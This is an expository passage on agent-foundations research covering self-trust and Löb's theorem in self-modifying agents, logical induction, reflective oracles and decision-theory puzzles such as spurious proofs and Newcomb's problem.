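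The other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. It also adds a rule that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the dam program may take an action only if it can prove that the reservoir will be safe for κ days afterward.

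- Installing the successor takes one day, and the parent can prove directly that nothing will go wrong on that day.
- The successor will then act only if it has a proof that its action keeps the reservoir safe for κ days.
- If κ is greater than 0, the parent can conclude that the action keeps the reservoir safe for κ − 1 days.
- One day plus κ − 1 days makes κ days. If κ is 0, there are no days to worry about.
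- So the parent can approve a successor that uses the same system and the same rule.

The new rule does not cause a contradiction. It has no effect when κ is 0, and if everything the system proves is true when κ is n, then the rule also holds when κ is n + 1. So κ can be as large as anyone likes. However, the agent cannot tell whether its guarantee covers three days or three billion days. Soares says it is unclear what κ represents to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a system. He presents both constructions as technical victories, not as realistic ways for an agent to reason.

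Trust is harder to prove when the successor has sensors, because the parent does not know what they will show. The parent could check that the successor behaves well for every combination of readings, but even 20 on-off sensors have 1,048,576 combinations. A more general method uses all of ZF to describe how the successor's beliefs correspond to the world. Each parent then needs a stronger system than its successor, so the systems again get weaker with each generation. According to Soares, the 2013 paper suggests that parametric polymorphism could probably solve this, but does not include a proof.

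### Acting on less than truth

Weaver thought the two constructions were clever but had "a nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. "Nonstandard" is a technical term here. The axioms of the repaired tower, for example, cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of number systems that also contain infinitely large elements.

His own approach changes what an agent needs to know before it acts. He calls a statement assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" but leave out "if A is assertible, then A". He thinks the omitted axiom is suspect because it would approve every justification at once, including any that relied on the axiom itself. For similar reasons, he does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not assertible.

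With these axioms, an agent's system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. This does not contradict Gödel, because the system has no general rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. Weaver also shows that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible.

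He then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". If a machine's assistant has proved A, the machine can now act without checking the proof, because A is provable and therefore assertible. A machine that has proved "A or □A" can also act.

The rule even helps in a case where ordinary proof cannot. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a system could always go from "every case of A is provable" to "A holds in every case". Weaver shows that this is impossible for any consistent system that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list:

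1. Let A(g) be the statement that the number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in the system.
2. If g does not encode such a proof, the system can prove A(g) by checking.
3. If g does encode one, the system is inconsistent and can prove everything, including A(g).
4. So the system can prove that A(g) is provable for every g.
5. If it could go on to prove that A(g) holds for every g, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

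In Weaver's system, the agent concludes only that "A(g) holds for every g" is assertible, which is enough for it to act.

A successor that acts independently is harder to approve than an assistant, because the parent has to endorse all its future decisions at once. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by limiting the second machine to proving theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff would object to this restriction. They want agents to treat themselves as part of the world, and an agent that cannot change part of itself could build a separate machine that makes the change.

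For successors that do act, Weaver offers a construction that he admits is also nonstandard. The first agent acts only if it can prove that the goal G is assertible to some degree κ₁, where degree 2 means "it is assertible that G is assertible", and so on. Its successor needs one degree fewer, the next agent one fewer again, and each parent can approve the next agent because its own reasoning adds the missing degree. If κ₁ were 5, the degrees would soon run out, so Weaver leaves them all unspecified and requires only that each is one greater than the next. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these requirements, so no contradiction follows, but they cannot satisfy all of them. The agent can conclude only that its goal is assertible to an unspecified degree, not that it will achieve the goal.

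### Stronger assumptions and weaker logics

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned some of this theory into working software. They used HOL4, a proof assistant, which helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Their method lets a user infer A from "A is provable", but it requires assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove there is one. With this assumption, the user can build a model of the proof assistant's logic inside that logic and show that whatever the logic proves without the assumption is true in the model. For systems that replace themselves, the method needs an infinite series of such assumptions. An agent that used it would rely on axioms it could not justify from more ordinary ones.

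*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) avoids Löb's theorem by removing a step from its proof. Philosophers and computer scientists use formal logics to describe what an agent knows and believes. Many of these logics include an axiom that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. This corresponds to PA's ability to prove that □A implies □□A. Ahrenbach shows that the most widely used logics break down if agents can think about sentences like L. In the most popular logic of knowledge, the agent ends up "knowing" every statement, including false ones.

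Ahrenbach's two replacement logics leave out the axiom. One of them requires that an agent believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. Such agents can hold beliefs without being aware of them. This may describe human belief well, but it doesn't help an agent that relies on PA, because □A → □□A is a theorem of PA and a designer cannot remove it. Ahrenbach also does not apply his logics to approving a successor.

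A more drastic option is to do without infinity. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard notes that, according to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. He proposes defining agents and their environments without infinite sets, and offers a consistent and complete logic for the agents to use. Löb's theorem applies only to systems that can express enough arithmetic, so a sufficiently limited logic could avoid it. But an agent confined to such a logic could not reason about all whole numbers at once, which even PA can do.

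### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine came ten years before the tiling paper and has a similar rule. It works roughly like this:

1. The machine spends part of its time on its ordinary task and part searching for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility function.
2. The search looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search.
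3. If the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The new program can change anything, including the method of searching for proofs.

The machine can still make some improvements despite Löb's theorem. If it finds a faster way to multiply numbers, for example, it can prove directly that the new method gives the same answers as the old one, without needing a general guarantee about its own proofs.

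It is harder to prove that switching is worthwhile when the new program will go on rewriting itself. The machine may have to show that the later rewrites will be beneficial, when all it has to go on is that each will come with a proof. If the new program uses the same axioms, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. Adding an axiom that its own proofs are always correct would make the system inconsistent, and the machine could then "prove" that any rewrite was an improvement. The seriousness of the obstacle for a particular Gödel machine depends on its axioms and the rewrites it considers. It matters most for open-ended self-improvement, which is the design's main attraction.

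### Whether self-improvement needs proofs

On the web forum LessWrong, a researcher who had worked on program verification argued that the obstacle affects only a naive use of proofs. An AI chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into a few groups and list every move between groups that a new program might cause. For the dam, the groups could be "low", "high" and "overflowing". If no move on the list leads to "overflowing", the new program is safe. A computer can check this without proving anything about the reliability of its own proof system.

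A defender of MIRI's work replied that this helps when there is only one modification, but the designers need confidence in a long series of them. The millionth AI will use principles that neither the designers nor the first AI understands, so nobody can list its possible behaviour in advance. The designers can only argue in general terms that the millionth AI is safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. This argument depends on inferring "safe" from "proved safe". The defender added that the critic was already relying on this inference, because requiring a proof for each change reassures only someone who thinks that proved changes are safe.

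People predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well without formal proofs, and the critic thought an AI might reason in a similar way that was reliable enough. The defender agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that such reasoning could support billions of modifications. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, a billion changes would produce about 1,000 serious errors. The critic also wanted a concrete example of an AI that would meet the obstacle. The defender could offer only toy models, since nobody at the time could write down a design for a general AI.

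Someone else in the discussion imagined an AI that bakes cakes inside a box, which also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module blocks any action that might press the button. If the AI may also edit its own code, the module should easily approve a faster way to sort a list. The defender's argument applies when an edit would replace the safety module with a more intelligent one, whose decisions the old module cannot predict.

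Other critics questioned the idea of self-modification. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* pointed out that nearly all learning is a form of self-modification, and that existing AI programs do it all the time. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post about tiling research, suggested assuming a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, which might make it easier to prove that the AI has desirable properties. Such an AI could still become very capable, but designers would have to make sure it did not build another AI without the fixed level.

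AI systems can improve other AI systems without proofs, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the August 2026 experiments. But that was a single step between models, so it does not show that the approach would be safe over a million steps. Another option is to give up certainty and have agents reason with probabilities, since the Löbian obstacle does not directly apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for such agents.

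## Giving an agent beliefs about unproved mathematics and about itself

An agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs still has to decide how probable an unproved statement is, and ordinary probability theory provides no way to do this. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a machine in a box that drops a ball into one of two chutes. If an observer doesn't know which machine is in the box, the theory works well, because the observer can give each possible machine a probability and calculate how likely the ball is to come out at the top. But if the observer has a complete blueprint, the theory treats the observer as certain where the ball will go, because the blueprint settles it and the theory assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from what they know. In practice, the machine might be so complicated that nobody could trace the ball's path in a lifetime.

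Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that thinking alone can remove, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed. An agent faces logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a program.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue that probability theory does not allow uncertainty about unproved mathematical claims, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

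1. Suppose the claim is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7" is a truth of mathematics.
2. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it.
3. So a reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

If the claim is false, the same argument makes the reasoner just as sure that the digit is not a 7. So anyone who follows the laws exactly must already know every digit of π.

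### Weighing complete theories

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities to respect logic fully. In a complete theory, every sentence is either true or false, with no contradictions. PA neither proves nor disproves some sentences, so there are many ways to complete it. Gaifman gave each complete theory a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and defined the probability of a sentence as the total weight of the theories in which it is true. If a sentence has probability 0.6, its negation has 0.4, and anything it implies has at least 0.6. Such probabilities are called coherent.

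No reasoner with limited time can have fully coherent beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein describe an approximation in which the reasoner considers every assignment of true and false to sentences in which it has not yet found a contradiction. The reasoner must still choose how much weight to give each assignment. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed building a theory by drawing sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the theory. Soares and Fallenstein found neither this proposal nor one Paul Christiano made in 2014 fully satisfactory, partly because nobody knew which properties to require.

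Coherence in the long run is not enough. Suppose a slow program outputs a single number on input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the number is 0 and also 100% sure that it is 1 until the program finishes. Its beliefs would become coherent then, but it should have noticed much earlier that the two claims could not both be true.

Will Sawin and Demski found in 2013 that some attractive properties cannot go together:

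- A program can approximate the probabilities, with estimates that eventually settle.
- Every sentence that the axioms do not refute has a probability above 0.
- As the reasoner checks more and more cases of a general rule, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", and all of them hold, its belief in the rule approaches certainty.

No set of probabilities can have all three properties and also satisfy even a very weak form of coherence. Hutter and others had defined a distribution that seemed desirable in other ways, but Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it. A designer who wants a usable method therefore has to give up at least one desirable property.

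### Probabilities that refer to themselves

At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the workshop's result as a "loophole" in this theorem.

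The four researchers replaced "true" with a probability P and added a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences could refer to their own probabilities. They then required P to know its own values approximately. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\text{“}\varphi\text{”}) < b\big) = 1$$

For example, if φ has probability 0.7, then the statement "the probability of φ is between 0.69 and 0.71" has probability 1. The same holds for any narrower range around 0.7, but the condition never requires certainty that the value is exactly 0.7.

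This small gap prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1".

1. Suppose the probability of G is less than 1. By the condition, the statement that it is less than 1 has probability 1.
2. That statement is G itself, so G has probability 1, which contradicts the supposition. So G must have probability 1.
3. P is therefore wrong about G, because it gives probability 1 to the claim that G's probability is below 1.
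4. However, P also gives probability 1 to the claims that G's probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. The error is smaller than any fraction.

The researchers proved that a P with this property exists, but they had no method for computing it.

Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles in ordinary logic also arise in early probabilistic logics. Fallenstein found in 2014 that one of these, which assigns probabilities using a function P, is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in an endless series leaves a button for a later agent to press. In one example, all the agents use P, and each presses the button unless P assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it.

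1. Suppose that for some agent, say agent 5, the probability that a later agent presses is below 1.
2. The probability that someone after agent 6 presses is then below 1 too, since anyone after agent 6 is also after agent 5.
3. By the reflection condition, P gives probability 1 to the statement in step 2. Agent 6 presses if that statement is true, so P also gives probability 1 to agent 6 pressing.
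4. Agent 6 comes after agent 5, so the probability that a later agent presses is 1. This contradicts step 1.
5. The supposition therefore fails for every agent. They all leave the button alone, and nobody presses it.

The error is no longer harmless. P gives probability 1 to the claim that someone will press the button, and the claim is false.

MIRI's *New report* (January 2015) introduced a paper by Soares and Fallenstein on logical uncertainty and acknowledged that no satisfactory theory of it existed. MIRI's main attempt at one appeared the following year.

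### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market that trades in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.3, it has to buy or sell shares in that sentence at 30 cents. The market has three parts:

- A deductive process adds proved theorems to a list every day. For example, by day n the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
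- The reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and may change its prices each day.
- Traders are programs. On day n, a trader writes a rule for what to buy and sell at that day's prices. It must finish writing within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call such programs efficient.

The market also needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable. If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, shares in it and in its negation would both be worth nothing, although one of the two must be true.

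Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world marks each sentence true or false, consistently with the theorems proved so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose PA can prove "A or B" but can't settle either one. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5 even though A and B remain unsettled.

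A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked about $50. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without further risk.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. The criterion weakens a standard used in a classic argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker set up bets the person is sure to lose. Nobody with limited time can meet that standard, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one logical fact that the person does not. A logical inductor is protected only against bookmakers that are efficient programs and can't take unlimited risks.

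### Pricing the digits of pi

Consider one sentence for each day, which claims that a certain digit of π is a 7. The digits are so far along that nobody can calculate one by the day its sentence comes up. Suppose one in ten of the sentences is true, and no efficient rule can pick out a group in which the share is higher or lower. If the reasoner keeps pricing the new sentences at 0.05, a trader can do the following:

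1. It buys one share in each of 20 sentences, for $1 in total.
2. It waits until the deductive process has settled all 20. On average two are true, so the trader collects $2.
3. It buys shares in 20 new sentences and repeats the process.

The trader makes an average of $1 a round and never has more than $1 in unsettled shares. It may lose money for a while, but one sentence in ten is true in the long run, so its gains can grow without limit while its losses stay limited. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 0.05. At 0.15, a trader could profit by selling, since it would take in $3 for every 20 shares and pay out about $2.

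The price of each day's new sentence must therefore approach 0.1. If a quick rule could identify positions where 7s were more common, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it. The price of each sentence eventually moves to 0 or 1, once the reasoner has had time to work out the digit.

### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a program that meets the criterion. It has to deal with infinitely many traders, and with the fact that the traders' orders depend on prices that it has not set yet. It does this in four steps:

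1. It goes through every possible trading program paired with every possible time limit, and cuts off any program that runs over. This produces a numbered list of all efficient traders. On day n, only the first n of them trade.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders when necessary, so that the copy can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
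3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm". Trader k with budget b counts for $2^{-k-b}$ of its normal size.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The firm can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so its total gain stays below $1. This limits every trader in the firm. For example, the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $2 counts for 1/32 of its normal size, so if it made $96, it would bring the firm $3. The other copies have fixed budgets and small weights, and together they can cost the firm at most $2. The firm would then gain at least $1, which is impossible, so this copy can never make $96. Every other trader faces a similar limit, though it may be much higher.

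The fourth step requires that suitable prices exist, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they do if the firm's orders change smoothly with the prices. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. The theorem implies that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys shares only for $1 and sells them only for nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The program tries one set of prices after another until it finds one close enough.

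For this reason, traders cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling. A trader can buy less and less as a price approaches 0.5, stop at 0.5, and gradually start selling above it, but it cannot place a large buy order at 0.499 and a large sell order at 0.5.

### Learning ahead of proof

A trader can profit from any efficiently recognisable pattern that the prices ignore, so a logical inductor has to learn these patterns. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only for one input at a time, by running the program. On day n the inductor assigns a price to the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". This price approaches 1 as n grows, even if proving each sentence takes far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust the unproved claims of his colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan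 after checking enough of them.

The reasoner also learns how sentences are related. Even when it can't predict whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on the next input, the probabilities it assigns to the three outputs will add up to nearly 1. This avoids the earlier problem of a reasoner being sure of two incompatible answers.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. Being hard to exploit is a simple criterion, and the best reason to think it captures something important about good reasoning is that so many other properties follow from it.

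A logical inductor lacks the third property on Sawin and Demski's list, certainty about a general rule after checking its cases. PA can't prove its own consistency, and a logical inductor that works from PA never becomes certain of it. The inductor does become confident about limited versions. If PA is consistent, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than $10^n$ symbols" approaches 1. But the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

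The price cannot fall to 0 because a trader could buy one share when it drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, spending less than $1 in total. If the price kept falling towards 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world, and would exploit the market. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from rising to 1.

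### Sentences about the reasoner's own prices

PA can describe the algorithm, so the market includes sentences about its own prices, such as "my price on day n is below 0.5". This sentence is true if the price is below 0.5, in which case traders should buy, and false otherwise, in which case they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would be stable. If their orders must change continuously with the price, there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell.

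Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences in which the nth sentence says that its own price on day n will be below 0.5. They prove that these prices approach 0.5 as n grows, and end up so close to it that no efficient trader can predict whether the next one will be slightly above or slightly below. If the sentences say "below 0.8" instead, the prices approach 0.8. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how sure you are that you will be less than 80% sure of this very claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow. Becoming more confident in the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you a reason to believe it, so your confidence ends up very close to 80%.

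Other sentences about prices cause less trouble. If the day's price of some sentence is 0.7, a logical inductor learns to give a price near 1 to "that price is between 0.6 and 0.8" and near 0 to "that price is between 0.1 and 0.2". It can be wrong when the true price is within a small margin of the edge of the range, but this margin shrinks with time.

A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. Its current probability for a sentence approaches the probability it expects to assign later, so it won't expect to become more confident on average. It also treats a high future probability as evidence. Suppose it gives a conjecture a probability of 0.3 today. If it considers only the cases in which it will assign a probability above 0.95 next month, it will give the conjecture a probability of about 0.95 or more. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from trusting itself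 in this way. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because it relies on expectations that are only approximately right.

A logical inductor does not trust its future beliefs blindly. Consider the sentence "On day 100, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the inductor assumes on day 50 that this probability will be 0.5 or higher, the sentence must be false, even though the inductor will later consider it at least as likely as not. A logical inductor learns to recognise such cases. If it assumes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, its answer is about 0.5. The theorem about self-trust would be false if its conditions had sharp cutoffs, so it uses slightly blurred ones.

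### What logical induction does not provide

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by trying every possibility. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They hoped later work would measure how much accuracy a faster version would lose.

Nearly all the guarantees apply only in the long run. If someone changed every price to 0 on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, since no trader can make unlimited gains from one bad day. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that the reasoner's beliefs are sensible on any particular day.

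No program can calculate how long the reasoner needs to become confident in a theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and name a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that level if the sentence is provable. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is unprovable, its price settles below 1, so it would eventually be below one of these levels after the named day. But this is impossible, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable in PA.

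Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent what to do or what to think about. A useful agent would spend its limited computing time on the claims that matter for its next decision, but the algorithm sets prices for whatever its traders trade. To choose an action, an agent may also need to work out what would happen if its program produced a different output from the one it will produce. Mathematicians can answer some questions about impossible situations like this, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's performance on such questions as "interesting but unclear".

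### Reflective oracles

Logical inductors learn about themselves gradually. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano instead asked how agents could predict each other with unlimited computing power. Two agents can't do this by simulating each other, because neither simulation would finish. A procedure that could always predict a program's output would also lead to a contradiction, because someone could write a program that looks up its own predicted output and then does the opposite.

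Their solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Someone gives it a program and a number p, and it reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may use random numbers and may consult the same oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle answers yes.
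- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

A program can ask an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, and then do the opposite. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would say yes and the program would output 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would say no and the program would output 1. The only consistent possibility is that the probability is exactly 0.5, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that some oracle answers consistently for all programs at once.

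The same reasoning explains how players can predict each other in a game. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to choose heads, and chooses accordingly. If Bob were more likely to choose heads, Ann would always choose heads, so Bob would always choose tails, a contradiction. If he were more likely to choose tails, a similar contradiction would follow. So Bob must choose heads exactly half the time, and by the same argument so must Ann. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

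### Agents that can learn about their equals

Reflective oracles also help with an older difficulty in game theory, the grain of truth problem. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, can learn the truth only if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. When two such agents play each other repeatedly, each needs a hypothesis that describes the other, including the other's hypotheses about it. AIXI cannot have one, because none of its hypotheses contains an AIXI. Limiting the agents to simpler hypotheses doesn't help if choosing the best action then requires a strategy more complicated than any those hypotheses describe.

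*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this by letting the agents consider every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. It proves that a program with access to the oracle can also compute the best strategy for an agent with these hypotheses. The hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other, equally powerful agents of the same kind. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can represent its equals, but it still has no model of its own hardware.

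Cole Wyeth and colleagues continued this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They show that if the players' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, their strategies eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody may be able to tell when it has settled. Wyeth and colleagues think this makes the theory at least distantly plausible as a description of people.

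The assumption that all the players use the same oracle is harder to defend. The rules allow many oracles, which can give different answers when a probability is exactly p. If Ann and Bob used different oracles, their predictions of each other might be inconsistent. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is still an open question whether some reflective oracles are more natural than others. If some are, separate agents might have a reason to settle on the same one.

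## Choosing an action when others can predict or copy the agent

An agent with good beliefs about the world still has to decide what to do. The delivery robot chose between two roads by calculating what would happen on each. But the robot runs a program that will output only one road. If that is the short road, the statement "this program outputs the long road" is false in the same way as a wrong answer to a sum, yet the robot has to work out what would follow if it were true. Philosophers use the word "counterfactual" for a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action that it may not take. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no existing theory of counterfactuals could reliably identify the best action for such an agent.

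The prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic agent that plays against an exact copy of itself and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p.

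- Cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- Defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting looks better by 1 whatever the probability p that the other copy cooperates, so both copies defect and get 1 each. If the program had output "cooperate", both would have got 2. The calculation holds p fixed while the agent's own choice changes, so it includes cases where one copy cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen when identical programs are in identical situations. Many decision theorists still think defecting is rational, because neither player's choice affects the other's.

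Cooperating can have the higher expected payoff even when the copy is imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a defector 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But it is hard to say exactly what counts as a copy. For example, the other player might run the same algorithm written in another programming language.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

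An agent can also choose badly when no other agents are involved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is more than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

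Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". It seems that the agent should never find a proof of S, but it does if it searches for long enough.

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds a proof that favours the 5, so it takes the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
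4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 is worthless, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Suppose the agent instead searches for proofs about the value of each choice, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. It will take the $10 here, since the non-spurious proof is very short. But if working out the effects of a choice takes a long calculation, a spurious proof can be shorter because it skips that calculation.

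Probabilities don't solve the problem either. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any result given that action is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Designers could make the agent slightly unsure whether its hardware will work correctly, but it can then choose for bad reasons. For example, an agent might nearly always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too. It may keep going left for this reason alone, even if the right path is better.

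Another remedy is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but an unexpected action can have different results from a habitual one. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the employer can read its source code. The employer might overlook one random theft, but wouldn't hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. If the agent learned only from its random thefts, it might conclude that stealing is profitable.

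### Evidence and causes

The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, she leaves it empty.

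Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the box is full.

- Only box B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

So an evidential agent takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the action causes. One way to apply it is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, delete the arrows that lead into the agent's action, set the action by hand, and follow the remaining arrows forward. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the action to the contents of box B. If box B is full with probability p, the values are:

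- Only box B: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

A causal agent therefore takes both boxes and usually finds box B empty. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick described both lines of reasoning as seemingly valid.

The disagreement arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box and taking both have equal evidential value when 1,000,000q = 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box whenever q is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that versions with such modestly accurate predictions could actually happen. He argues that it is rational to take both boxes in them, and notes that 57 years of debate have not led to a consensus.

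EDT does well in Newcomb's problem but badly in the smoking lesion problem. The second problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then 20.6% of smokers avoid cancer, compared with 79.4% of non-smokers.
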